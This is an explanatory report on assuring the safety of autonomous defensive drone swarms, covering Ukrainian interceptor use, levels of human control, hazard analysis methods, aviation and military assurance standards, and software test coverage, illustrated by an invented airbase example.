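# Safety assurance of autonomous defensive drone swarms

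## What a defensive drone swarm is and what it means to assure one

A defensive drone swarm is a group of drones, called units, that coordinate among themselves to intercept incoming drones or missiles without a person steering each one. In 2026 such swarms exist mostly in trials, while Ukraine uses interceptor drones that people launch one at a time. Assuring a swarm means gathering and updating evidence that it is safe enough to use for the people below it, other aircraft and its own side. Much of the method comes from civil aviation, where engineers grade each function by the harm its failure could do and ask for more evidence at the higher grades. This method is harder to apply to a swarm because some of the swarm's behaviour arises only when units react to one another, and because it may have to use force before a person has had time to think.

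### Many cheap drones at once

Between 22 and 28 November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,900 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine, about 273 a day. Ukrainian forces shot down or jammed about 83% of them, according to General Staff figures that UA.News published in *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. More than 300 still got through. Of those, 255 were jet-powered.

Conventional air defence copes badly with such numbers, partly because of cost. A single air defence missile can cost millions of dollars, whereas the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs about $2,500. Missile supply is another reason. Ukraine's F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jet-powered drones it shoots down, and *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, on problems supplying their missiles.

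An interceptor drone destroys another drone by ramming it or exploding beside it. Ukraine proved interceptors in combat in 2025 and began using them at scale in 2026 (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026). UNN reported in *Next-generation interceptors* that Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026 alone.

Russia then increased its use of jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The older propeller-driven types fly at up to 185 km/h and the jet-powered Geran-5 at up to 603 km/h, according to N1's *Ukrajinci razvili novi dron za borbu protiv najbržih ruskih letjelica*. The higher speed can cut the time that mobile crews on the ground have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. Ukraine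 stopped about 55% of the jet-powered drones in September. By early December, according to Drapatyi, it was stopping at least 80% of them, compared with 95% or more of the propeller-driven ones.

Those lost seconds are the main reason to automate more of the sequence. But the published percentages measure only how many attackers were brought down. To judge safety, an engineer also needs to know where the wreckage landed, how close the interceptors flew to other aircraft, and how often an interceptor pursued the wrong object.

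### What Ukraine has in service

The most automated interceptor that Ukraine has described in any detail comes from MaXon Systems, a company in the country's defence technology cluster, Brave1. UNITED24 Media reported in May 2026 that the system gets its air surveillance data from the national radar network. According to *Next-generation interceptors*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, an operator watches the tracks of incoming drones, selects one and gives the command to engage. The software then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the enemy drone, follows it and engages it. The ministry says that 95% of the cycle from launch to destruction is automated, and that the system has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The developer went from prototype to combat in less than a year.

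The 95% figure is the share of the sequence that runs without a person, not how often the interceptor hits. No independent technical evaluation is public, as TechRadar pointed out in *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones*, and jamming, decoys, civil aircraft and friendly drones in the same airspace could make the task harder. Not all the new interceptors are this automated. A person still flies the one that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, presented in October 2026 after it had shot down two Geran-5s. Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Former Defense Minister showcases combat results of new interceptor drone* that his stated goal is a version that detects and intercepts with no operator.

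The ministry describes one interceptor pursuing one target that a person chose, and mentions no exchange of information between interceptors, so this is not yet a swarm. If four attackers arrive together, people decide which interceptor pursues which attacker.

### How far real swarms have got

In a true swarm, the units divide that work among themselves, but the word is often used more loosely. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, give the example of a light show in which 400 drones form the picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call it a swarm because the coordination succeeds. Biologists tend not to, because they care about how the pattern came about, and the drones follow a script while a starling flock does not. Vega and Nowzari side with the biologists and judge whether something is a swarm by the process that generates its behaviour rather than by how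 the result looks.

Some impressive displays don't meet that standard. The American company Swarm Defense Technologies has flown 1,000 quadcopters under one operator as an "air shield", but so far they can only take off, move in formation without colliding, and land, not intercept anything, as OBOZ.UA reported in *В США показали концепцию воздушного щита из 1000 дронов*. In another demonstration, which RTVI described in *Bloomberg*, five quadcopters flew at a parked tank, but an operator had divided the work by assigning each of them a part of the vehicle.

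The best recent evidence for a defensive swarm comes from Lockheed Martin (2026), which flew a system called CARI at T-REX, a US Army technology exercise, in September. Radar tracked a group of drones playing the attackers. Software calculated where to block them, released the defending drones from a truck-mounted launcher and gave each one a task. The defenders flew out together, avoided collisions and formed a three-dimensional barrier across the attackers' path. As the attackers moved, split up or accelerated, the software recalculated the defenders' positions and the barrier changed shape. The barrier stayed effective after two drones temporarily lost their connection. One operator managed all the defenders and could switch them to a mode in which individual drones lock onto individual attackers.

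That is a real division of labour under changing conditions, but the account comes from the product's maker, Lockheed Martin. The company reports a lock on targets but doesn't say how many were intercepted, and the test took place on an exercise range, with no town or passing helicopters to avoid.

Government trials have been smaller. British forces and two industry teams ran an eight-week experiment in which eight drones flew under command as one group, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*, with further trials due in 2026 and 2027. In June, Australian, British and American soldiers launched up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain, and software split up the search area, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Neither trial was about interception.

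Sources seem to disagree about how much swarms have been used in combat. The Cipher Brief, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report in 2025, described more than 100 Ukrainian uses of software from the company Swarmer, each with three to eight drones. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, wrote in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 missions since April 2024. But Robert Tollast wrote in July 2026 that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and that "single operator, multi-platform" was a better name for current practice (RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*). The numbers probably count different things, since software can support a mission by helping one person manage several drones, without the drones dividing any work among themselves. Tollast's reading fits the rest of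 the evidence better. Even a Chinese state-owned developer that praises its swarms lists adapting tactics to an opponent as unfinished work (Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

### An airbase with twenty interceptors

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which twenty interceptor drones guard an airbase. A town lies 5 km away, and a helicopter route runs close by. When attackers appear, the interceptors divide the targets among themselves. One supervisor watches the whole swarm on a screen and can halt it by sending a stop command by radio. Before the swarm may act, a person sets limits on the area, the time, the types of target and the number of engagements. An engagement is a use of force by an interceptor against a selected target.

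The town is only 5 km from the base, and a Geran-5 at full speed covers that distance in about 30 seconds. The radio link matters as much as the short distance. In Lockheed Martin's demonstration, the barrier kept working when two drones lost their connection, and this was counted as a strength. At the airbase, however, the stop command cannot reach a drone that keeps operating without a connection.

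Some of what the 20 units do together is emergent behaviour, which comes from units interacting with each other and their surroundings and is not written into any single unit. Suppose each unit follows a simple rule to keep its distance from its nearest neighbours without leaving the area. Although no unit holds a plan of the perimeter, the rule produces the group behaviour the designers wanted. The units spread out until they cover the whole perimeter, and if one drops out, its neighbours move into the space.

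Now suppose that each unit also turns towards the most urgent target within its range. Three neighbouring units detect the same incoming drone and go after it. They leave a stretch of the perimeter undefended and could collide as they converge at high speed. Each unit has done what its designers intended, so a test of one unit, however thorough, would have found nothing wrong.

Vega and Nowzari distinguish *nominal* emergence, as in a clock, where anyone can trace how the parts produce the whole, from *weak* emergence, as in a flock, where the connection exists but its workings are unclear. They suggest that a group with no weak emergence is inflexible and would struggle in unknown or fast-changing conditions. An air attack creates such conditions, so whoever assures a defensive swarm has to deal with emergent behaviour and cannot simply remove it by scripting every movement.

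### Degrees of human involvement

How much the evidence must show about the software depends on which tasks are left to a person. There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the US terms serve as a common reference. They come from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023; in 2026 the White House ordered another review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the directive's categories to the "loop" phrases that academics prefer.

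| US category | Who or what selects the target | The person's part | Loop phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Selects each target, or a specific group of targets | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon | Watches, and can stop it | On the loop |
| Autonomous | The weapon | Activates it, and need do nothing more | Out of the loop |

Ukraine's interceptor is semi-autonomous, for all its 95%, because a person picks every target. The airbase swarm is operator-supervised.

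The category does not follow from the hardware alone. Just Security gives the case of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve or abort each engagement. A machine capable of more was in use as a semi-autonomous weapon. A change of policy could move it to another category overnight without a line of new code, and the evidence would then have a gap. While a person approves every target, that approval is a barrier against mistakes, and the argument for safety can lean on it. Take the approval away and the software's own target recognition has to carry the load. (In the US the category also affects who must approve the weapon.)

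Swarms also blur the boundary when a target group breaks up after a person has selected it. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon engage a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A Just Security article describes a swarm sent against a formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive leaves open whether the separate tanks still count as the selected group. The same thing could happen within seconds over the airbase, where a supervisor might select a cluster of 12 incoming drones that then splits into three, with a helicopter near one of the parts.

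### What it means to assure the swarm

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Suppose one requirement for the airbase swarm is that no unit comes within 500 metres of the helicopter route. Verifying this would require analysis, simulation and flight tests to show that the units keep that distance, including when several of them chase a target towards the route.

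*Validation* means showing that the stated requirements are the right ones for the real use. A helicopter pilot may leave the route in bad weather or to pick up a casualty. The swarm could then pass every test of the 500-metre rule and still hit the helicopter, because the rule protects the route rather than the aircraft. Fink and Westlake similarly point out that a drone that navigates perfectly but strikes the wrong target has failed. For swarms, validation may well be the harder half, since someone has to imagine what the group could do before writing a requirement against it.

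*Certification* is a formal finding by an authority that the required evidence exists. It cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong, and its usefulness depends on whether the authority required the right evidence.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the airbase, the top claim might be that the swarm is safe enough to guard this base, within these pre-set limits, with one trained supervisor. That claim rests on narrower ones, such as that units stay clear of helicopters, that wreckage does not fall on the town, and that the stop command reaches every unit in time. Each claim has its own evidence, and a critic can check the structure for its weakest part. Deciding what is "safe enough" also means comparing the risk of using the swarm with the risk of keeping it on the ground, since attackers who get through kill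 people too. The case covers only the stated use, so somebody has to make it again if the number of units doubles or the swarm moves to a base with houses up to the fence.

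## Finding the hazards and choosing the assurance level

The claims in a safety case come from a list of hazards that engineers must write before the swarm flies. If the list omits a hazard, nobody will write a requirement against it or test for it. Aviation engineers usually build this list with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the system has to do, ask how each function could fail, rate the harm, and derive an assurance level, which sets how much evidence the function needs.

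### From functions to levels

One function of the airbase swarm is to decide which interceptor pursues which attacker. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) gives three questions that engineers typically ask about a function like this.

- Could the system perform it when it shouldn't? The swarm might assign an interceptor to a passing helicopter.
- Could the system fail to perform it when it should? An attacker might fly in with no interceptor assigned to it.
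- Could the system perform it wrongly? Three interceptors might receive the same target and converge on it.

Engineers then rate the worst harm that each failure could plausibly cause. In civil aviation, each grade of harm comes with a maximum failure rate and a design assurance level (DAL).

| Severity of the failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
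| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| No safety effect | None set | E |

The rates suit hardware because parts wear out and break at frequencies that engineers can measure or estimate. Software doesn't wear out, but its faults are present from the start and appear when certain inputs trigger them. Nobody can test a program for a billion hours (about 114,000 years). For software, the level therefore mainly sets how thoroughly the developers must specify, check and test it.

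Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, applied the procedure to an unarmed swarm that searches for missing people. They rated both a collision of several drones and a stranger taking control of the swarm as catastrophic. They rated loss of the command link as major and failure to find the missing person as minor. Although few people live in the search area, they rated the uncontrolled crash of one drone as hazardous because the drone could stray into civil airspace or hit the rest of the swarm.

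A function with a bad rating does not always need the highest assurance level. Designers can duplicate the function, build the copies differently so that one mistake doesn't make both fail, or add an independent check. No part of Giacomossi and colleagues' design needs DAL A. Their coordination software could cause a collision by broadcasting a corrupted flight path, but they leave it at DAL D because a separate monitor, built to DAL B, checks its commands.

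That saving depends on the monitor catching at least 99.91% of faults. If the coordination software sent bad data once in 10,000 hours, the failure rate the paper assumes for the flight computer, the monitor would miss about 9 bad commands in 100 million hours. That is just within the limit for a hazardous failure. But the paper rates the resulting collision as catastrophic, which has a limit 100 times stricter. The drones' own collision avoidance would have to make up the difference, and it too is only DAL D. When engineers add a check to justify a lower level, they should compare the combined failure rate with the limit for the final accident's severity.

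### Looking for unsafe commands as well as broken parts

Functional hazard assessment works best when harm starts with a failure. But a swarm can cause harm even when every part works, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) suits that case better. Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as the death of a helicopter crew, and the system states that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down and information coming back up. For each command, the team asks what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it would do harm, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or stops it too soon. Finally, the team works out how each unsafe command could happen, including cases where nothing has broken.

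At the airbase, one such command is the message by which an interceptor tells its neighbours that it has taken a target. If the message arrives half a second late, which is within the radio's specification, two neighbours may already have turned towards the same attacker, leaving three interceptors converging on it. An engineer looking only for radio failures would miss this, because the radio worked as specified. An engineer using STPA would also examine what happens when the message arrives late.

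The STPA questions cover two hazards with the stop command. The first is that the unit ignores it. The second, which most people would miss, is that the unit obeys it at a bad moment. An interceptor that breaks off its pursuit above houses still has to come down somewhere, so the definition of "stop" needs to include where the unit goes next.

STPA looks like the better method for finding group hazards because it starts with the exchanges between units, which produce emergent behaviour. This judgement is based on how the two methods work, and a trial in which separate teams analysed the same swarm would be better evidence. A careful functional assessment can also catch some group hazards if the team lists functions of the group, such as keeping all the units apart. Giacomossi and colleagues did list collisions, but they traced a collision within the swarm to two drones being on a collision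 course and both layers of avoidance failing. The three safety rules they wrote out in full concern propulsion, navigation and communication, and none covers two working drones turning towards the same place.

STPA produces no failure rates or assurance level, and it finds only the interactions the team has drawn. A swarm of twenty units has 190 possible pairs, and each unit's neighbours keep changing, so in practice a team will draw two or three typical units and reason from those. It makes sense to use STPA to list the hazards and functional hazard assessment to grade their severity.

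### Three scales and what each was made for

The DAL scale was developed for aircraft with people on board. Patchett and colleagues point out that the rule behind the failure rates mainly concerns keeping passenger aircraft in the air or landing them safely, whereas a drone carries nobody and may be designed to crash safely. An interceptor differs even more from a passenger aircraft, since it may destroy itself when it succeeds.

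Flight hours are also an awkward unit for a weapon. For an interceptor that flies for ten minutes, 1 in 10 million per hour is 1 in 60 million per flight. That figure spreads the risk evenly over the ten minutes, but the swarm can only shoot down the wrong aircraft while it is engaging something. A limit per engagement would be more informative for the people at the airbase.

Civil drone authorities use a different scale, the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI and grades a whole operation, including its crew and maintenance. It comes from the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), published by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The aim is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The limit for collisions with crewed aircraft is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly look out for each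 other, and one per billion where air traffic control keeps them apart.

The level depends on a ground class and an air class. The ground class comes from the size and top speed of the drone and the number of people below. Suppose an airbase interceptor is less than a metre across but can reach 75 m/s (270 km/h), enough to catch a propeller-driven attacker. Its speed puts it in the column for aircraft up to 8 metres across. Over a base closed to the public its ground class is 2, and over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre it is 7, the highest that SORA handles. An interceptor fast enough for a Geran-5 would score 9 over the same suburb. (JARUS gives credit for protective measures and lets applicants argue that the table is too harsh on a small, fast drone.)

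The air class runs from *a*, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to *d*, where they are common. If the interceptors stay over the closed base, the swarm is at SAIL I in class *a*, II in *b*, IV in *c* and VI in *d*. So the helicopter route could affect the level more than anything inside the drones. Closing the route during an attack might lower the swarm from SAIL IV to I, provided every helicopter pilot knows about the closure and can obey it.

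The assessment covers the town in a separate step on containment, meaning how reliably the drones stay inside their area. JARUS considers all land within three minutes' flight or 5 km, whichever is farther, so the town is always included. But the step uses the average population density of all that land, and a wide belt of fields can make that average much lower than the town's density.

SORA doesn't cover much of what makes the airbase swarm dangerous, so a SAIL for an armed swarm reflects the risks of flight but not of combat. JARUS excludes the added hazards of weapons and explosives on board and leaves collisions between two drones to a future revision. It expects operators to have their own plan for keeping their drones apart and recommends checking for failures that could affect several drones at once. It counts only the deaths of people who have no part in the operation. The European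 Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept these limits when it adopted the method in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

**MIL-STD-882.** The US military's system safety standard covers weapons. The edition in force in mid-2026 was the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which amends a 2012 text. Its successor, edition F, may take a while. It was still only a plan when DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard.

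The severity table in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* covers injury, financial loss and environmental damage. Engineers combine a mishap's severity with its probability to get a risk level from low to high. They can't do the same for software, because the chance that one software function fails is very hard to determine and past data don't help. Instead, they combine the severity with how much control the software has to get an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most analysis and testing. The table below leaves out environmental damage and software with little or no control.

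| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss | Index: nobody can step in safely | Index: there is time to step in | Index: someone must complete the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million | 3 | 3 | 4 |
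| Negligible | Injury that costs no working day | Under $100,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Moving from human approval to supervision changes the index for target recognition that could kill someone. The index is 2 while a person has to complete each command to engage and the system has independent back-ups. It becomes 1 once the software engages by itself and the supervisor can only stop it. Whether the supervisor has enough time to step in doesn't affect the index when the possible harm is a death, but it does for lesser injuries.

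MIL-STD-882E fits the swarm best of the three, but not well. Its severity table rates both one death and 200 deaths as catastrophic, so it doesn't distinguish wreckage that kills a pedestrian from an attack on an airliner. Losing all 20 drones without hurting anyone would count as negligible, because at $2,500 each, the price of Ukraine's Sting, the whole swarm would cost $50,000. The control categories also classify one software function at a time, by whether something outside it can detect trouble and intervene, but each unit's behaviour in a swarm depends partly on software in its neighbours. The standard advises engineers to reassess older software when they connect it to other systems, but it has no separate grade for the behaviour of a group.

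The standard's definition of a mishap is also a problem, because it covers only events that cause *unintentional* harm, and weapons are meant to cause harm. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm that covers deaths, injuries and damage from military operations. It also included measures to limit such harm among the requirements that a programme must identify. The Pentagon plan behind the amendment gives examples of these measures, including the ability to abort a weapon after launch. The amendment makes it clearer that safety engineering covers cases where an interceptor hits its target as planned but the wreckage falls on a school.

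### The hazards at the airbase

A hazard is a state that comes before the accident. "An interceptor is pursuing a helicopter" describes a hazard because someone or something might still correct it, whereas by the time "an interceptor destroys a helicopter" is true, it is too late to act. The ratings in this table are a first draft that an assessment team would debate. They use the civil grades and do not yet allow for back-ups or monitors.

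| Hazard | How the group could cause it | Worst plausible harm | Severity and DAL | Does SORA cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit pursues a friendly or civil aircraft | One unit misidentifies it and the others accept the shared label | Everyone on board dies | Catastrophic, A | Accidental collision only |
| Units are on a collision course with each other | Several turn towards the same attacker | Wreckage or an explosion kills people below | Catastrophic, A | No |
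| An interception is about to drop debris on the town | Units leave an attacker to each other and engage it late | Residents die | Catastrophic, A | Falling drones, but not explosives |
| A unit leaves the permitted area | Units keeping their distance push one another outwards | A crash outside the base, or a unit on the helicopter route | Hazardous, B | Yes |
| A unit carries on after a stop command | A unit without a connection acts on old information from its neighbours | A mistaken engagement runs to its end | Hazardous, B | Partly, as loss of control |
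| An attacker gets through | Several units chase one attacker and ignore another | People on the base die | Minor, D, or catastrophic, A | No |

Some of these ratings depend on where the swarm is. A collision between two interceptors over an empty field costs $5,000 and hurts nobody, but the same collision over the base's fuel store could kill dozens. The team has to rate the worst case that the pre-set limits allow, which gives it a reason to tighten those limits. MIL-STD-882E ranks removing a hazard by design first, and procedures and training last. At the airbase, that means looking for a position from which the swarm can intercept without flying towards the town before relying on the supervisor to notice where an interception is heading.

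Giacomossi and colleagues could rate loss of the command link as only major because their drones are unarmed and can safely carry on or fly home without it. An armed drone that misses a stop command may be seconds from hitting something. A stricter team might well rate a missed stop command as catastrophic too, since the command is the last barrier against the first hazard in the table.

The military severity table would not help the team set priorities. Each of the first five hazards could kill at least one person, so all five are catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, and the software that contributes to them would all be at index 1.

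### Is failing to defend a safety hazard?

The last row of the table has two ratings because engineers can reasonably disagree about it. When the search swarm of Giacomossi and colleagues misses its target, a lost hiker may die, yet they rate this as minor and treat it as a mission failure, because the drones did not put the hiker in danger. By the same reasoning, a missed interception would also be minor, because the attacker kills the people on the base and the interceptor has only failed to save them.

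MIL-STD-882E leaves some room to treat a missed interception as a safety failure. It calls a function safety-critical if its "failure to operate" would directly result in a severe mishap, and air defence seems to fit that definition. But a mishap is unintentional harm, and the enemy's attack is deliberate. It is also debatable whether the harm results "directly" from the missed interception.

The choice moves the level from DAL D to DAL A and makes the permitted failure rate a million times smaller. No air defence comes near that rate. Even for the slower propeller-driven drones, Ukraine's commander-in-chief put the share stopped at 95% or more, so up to one in 20 could still get through. If every missed attacker counted as a catastrophic failure, no swarm could meet the requirement, and the base would have to do without one.

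Rating failure to defend as minor also makes abandoning the mission look safe. In the search swarm, a drone that loses contact with its neighbours flies home, which is sensible when the worst result is an unfinished search. At the airbase, an enemy who jams the radio could send all 20 interceptors home just as the attackers arrive, and the assessment would count this as only a minor failure.

The last row of the table combines two problems that seem best kept separate. An attacker evading a working swarm is a performance problem, and the swarm should have a required interception rate like any other air defence. A swarm that stops working because of its own fault while people depend on it is a safety hazard. Its severity depends on what else protects the base. If a missile battery backs up the swarm, the rating could stay low. If the commander has sent the battery elsewhere because the swarm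 is there, the same fault exposes people the battery would have protected, and the rating should rise to hazardous or catastrophic. The decision to approve the swarm should take into account the risk of keeping it on the ground, but that risk shouldn't lower the rating of any other hazard.

### A target for the swarm as a whole

Every rate so far applies to one aircraft. The reliability model of Giacomossi and colleagues, for instance, follows a single drone and shows that it could in theory stay below one uncontrolled crash in 10 million flight hours. Suppose each airbase interceptor did the same. With 20 of them in the air, and if their failures are independent, the chance of at least one crash in an hour is

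20 × 10⁻⁷ = 2 × 10⁻⁶,

or 2 in a million per swarm-hour. The people underneath face 20 times the risk that one drone would bring. To hold the whole swarm to 1 in 10 million, each unit would have to manage 1 in 200 million.

Targets set per flight hour can hide the risk from a whole swarm. Twenty drones flying together for an hour log 20 flight hours. If an authority counts each drone's hours separately, SORA's limit of one death per million flight hours allows the swarm 20 times as many deaths per hour of operation as a single drone. MIL-STD-882E describes probability separately for a single item and for a fleet, and a mishap that is unlikely for one item can be expected across the fleet. But a fleet in that sense is a number of separate machines, which need not affect one another.

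Failures may also not be independent. A faulty software update could bring down all 20 units together. If each unit's own crash rate stayed at 1 in 10 million, the average number of crashes per hour would be the same, but the crashes would come together in one rare event. That could be much worse for the town, and for a base left without its defence, than 20 single crashes spread over many years.

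The risk of collision grows faster than the number of units because collisions involve pairs. Ten units make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780. If every pair were equally likely to collide, doubling the swarm from 20 to 40 would roughly quadruple the risk. In a real swarm, most pairs are far apart most of the time, so the risk may grow more slowly until an attack draws many units to the same place.

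The sum of 2 in a million also leaves out everything that the group can do wrong while each unit works properly, which better motors or flight computers would do nothing to prevent. A target for the swarm needs at least two parts:

swarm rate = (number of units × unit failure rate) + rate of harmful group behaviour

Nobody can work out the risk from group behaviour by testing single drones, so that risk needs its own limit and evidence. If the airbase set a limit of one uncontrolled crash per 10 million swarm-hours and reserved half of it for group behaviour, the other half would be divided among the 20 interceptors, and each would have to stay below one crash per 400 million swarm-hours.

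## What the higher assurance levels demand

A higher DAL requires developers to specify the interceptors' flight software in more detail, test more of it and have other people check more of the results. It does not require them to measure a lower failure rate. DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, sets out these requirements.

### From DAL D to DAL A

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives that the developers must meet. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for aviation software, gives the numbers in this table. (Other published counts of the independent checks are three lower at every level.)

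| DAL | Objectives | Of these, with an independent check | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 5 | Tests against the top-level software requirements |
| C | 62 | 8 | Detailed requirements, tracing down to the code, statement coverage |
| B | 69 | 21 | Decision coverage, and checks that the design and code are testable and suit the computer they run on |
| A | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision coverage, and checks on machine code that doesn't trace to the source code |

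Of the 71 objectives at DAL A, 43 concern verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*.

The step from DAL D to DAL C adds the most objectives. At DAL D, the developers write top-level requirements for the software and test the finished program against them, but nobody has to examine its code. From DAL C upward, the developers also write detailed requirements and show which code implements each one.

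This tracing works in both directions. For example, the rule that no unit comes within 500 metres of the helicopter route might lead to a software requirement that a unit reject any path that comes closer. A detailed requirement gives the formula for the distance, a dozen lines of code calculate it, and a set of tests checks those lines. An engineer can follow the links down to find requirements that no code implements, and up to find code that serves no requirement, perhaps left over from a trial in which units were free to cross the route. Such code might never run in a test but still run during an attack.

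The main change above DAL C is who does the checking, as the number of objectives hardly grows. At DAL C, the programmer who wrote the distance calculation may also test it against the detailed requirements. At DAL B, someone else must test it, because a programmer who misread a requirement while writing the code will probably misread it again while writing the test.

Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The standard's stated purpose is to give a "level of confidence in safety" that satisfies the airworthiness rules, but it doesn't state explicitly why meeting the objectives achieves this. NASA researchers set out that reasoning in a report for the FAA, the US aviation authority, based on what the standard contains or implies. The system's requirements still need to be validated separately, because the objectives take them as given.

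### Three kinds of coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The tests must come from the requirements, and coverage then shows which code they missed. Each airbase interceptor might be programmed to engage only if the target is inside the area, the target is not friendly, and the engagement is authorised. In the code, the unit starts from "hold", and a single line changes this to "engage" if all three conditions are true.

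| Test | Inside the area? | Not friendly? | Authorised? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Engage |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Hold |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Hold |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Hold |

*Statement coverage*, which DAL C requires, means that every statement in the code has run at least once. Test 1 alone achieves this, since it runs the check and reaches the "engage" line. The developers could therefore report 100% coverage of this rule without any test in which the unit has to hold its fire.

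*Decision coverage*, which DAL B adds, means that the tests have made every decision come out both true and false. Test 1 and a test with all three conditions false would be enough. But if the programmer had typed "or" instead of the last "and", both tests would still pass, although the faulty program would engage anything, including a friendly helicopter outside the area, once someone had authorised an engagement.

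DAL A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition, and each time the correct result changes from "engage" to "hold". The program with the mistaken "or" fails all three because it outputs "engage" each time. A rule with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. For three conditions that is 4 tests instead of 8, and for ten conditions 11 instead of 1,024.

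Even MC/DC covers only the conditions in the code. If the programmer forgot "not friendly", three tests would completely cover the two remaining conditions. Tracing would catch this mistake, because the requirement would have no matching code. Neither method would catch a wrong input. Even if the rule were correct, the interceptor could attack a helicopter if the software that supplies "not friendly" mistook the helicopter for a drone.

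Coverage is also measured only within a single program. From DAL C up, developers have to test how the parts of a program pass data and control to each other, but DO-178C has no such objective for data and control passed between one drone's program and the copies running in its 19 neighbours. Three interceptors could all turn towards the same attacker while running fully covered code.

### Sharing a demanding target

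DAL A is expensive, and developers would like to use it for as little of the swarm as possible. ARP4754B, the guideline from the standards body SAE International for developing whole aircraft systems, offers a way to do this. When an accident can happen only if two independent functions both go wrong, they can share the target. For a catastrophic failure there are two permitted combinations:

- one function at DAL A and the other at DAL C or higher
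- both functions at DAL B.

Any further functions that share the target must also be at least DAL C, and a function that could cause the catastrophe alone stays at DAL A. The 2010 edition, ARP4754A, introduced this rule, and it remains in the current guidelines. For a hazardous failure, each level drops by one, so two functions at DAL C can replace one at DAL B. Giacomossi and colleagues use that combination in their search swarm, where each drone has two channels for flight and navigation. Their coordination software is harder to reconcile with the rule. It is at DAL D behind a monitor at DAL B, but they rate a collision as catastrophic, and neither combination permitted for a catastrophic failure allows a function at DAL D.

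To count as independent under the rule, the two functions need different requirements, and different people or methods should produce the software, so that one mistake doesn't end up in both. Patchett and colleagues add physical separation, so that a single failure such as a fire doesn't disable both.

The numbers show how much depends on this. In the search swarm, each channel fails about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times better than the limit for a hazardous failure. But suppose that one failure in 1,000 affects both channels together, perhaps because they share a power supply or a line of code. Those shared failures alone would come to

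10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

and that uses up the whole limit.

Redundancy protects a swarm of 20 interceptors against worn motors and flat batteries, but gives it almost no protection against software mistakes, because all 20 run the same program. Suppose the program has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a new type of decoy for a helicopter and letting it pass. The chance of all 20 making the mistake would be 1 in 10⁴⁰ if the units erred independently, but 1 in 100 if they had the same software and the same view. Real units see a target from different angles, so the true figure is somewhere in between, but a safety case can't simply assume that it is close to 1 in 10⁴⁰.

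Running different software on different units would help, though probably less than one would hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Units in a swarm also share information. If the first interceptor to see a helicopter mislabels it as an attacker and passes the label on, units running different software would still act on the same mistake.

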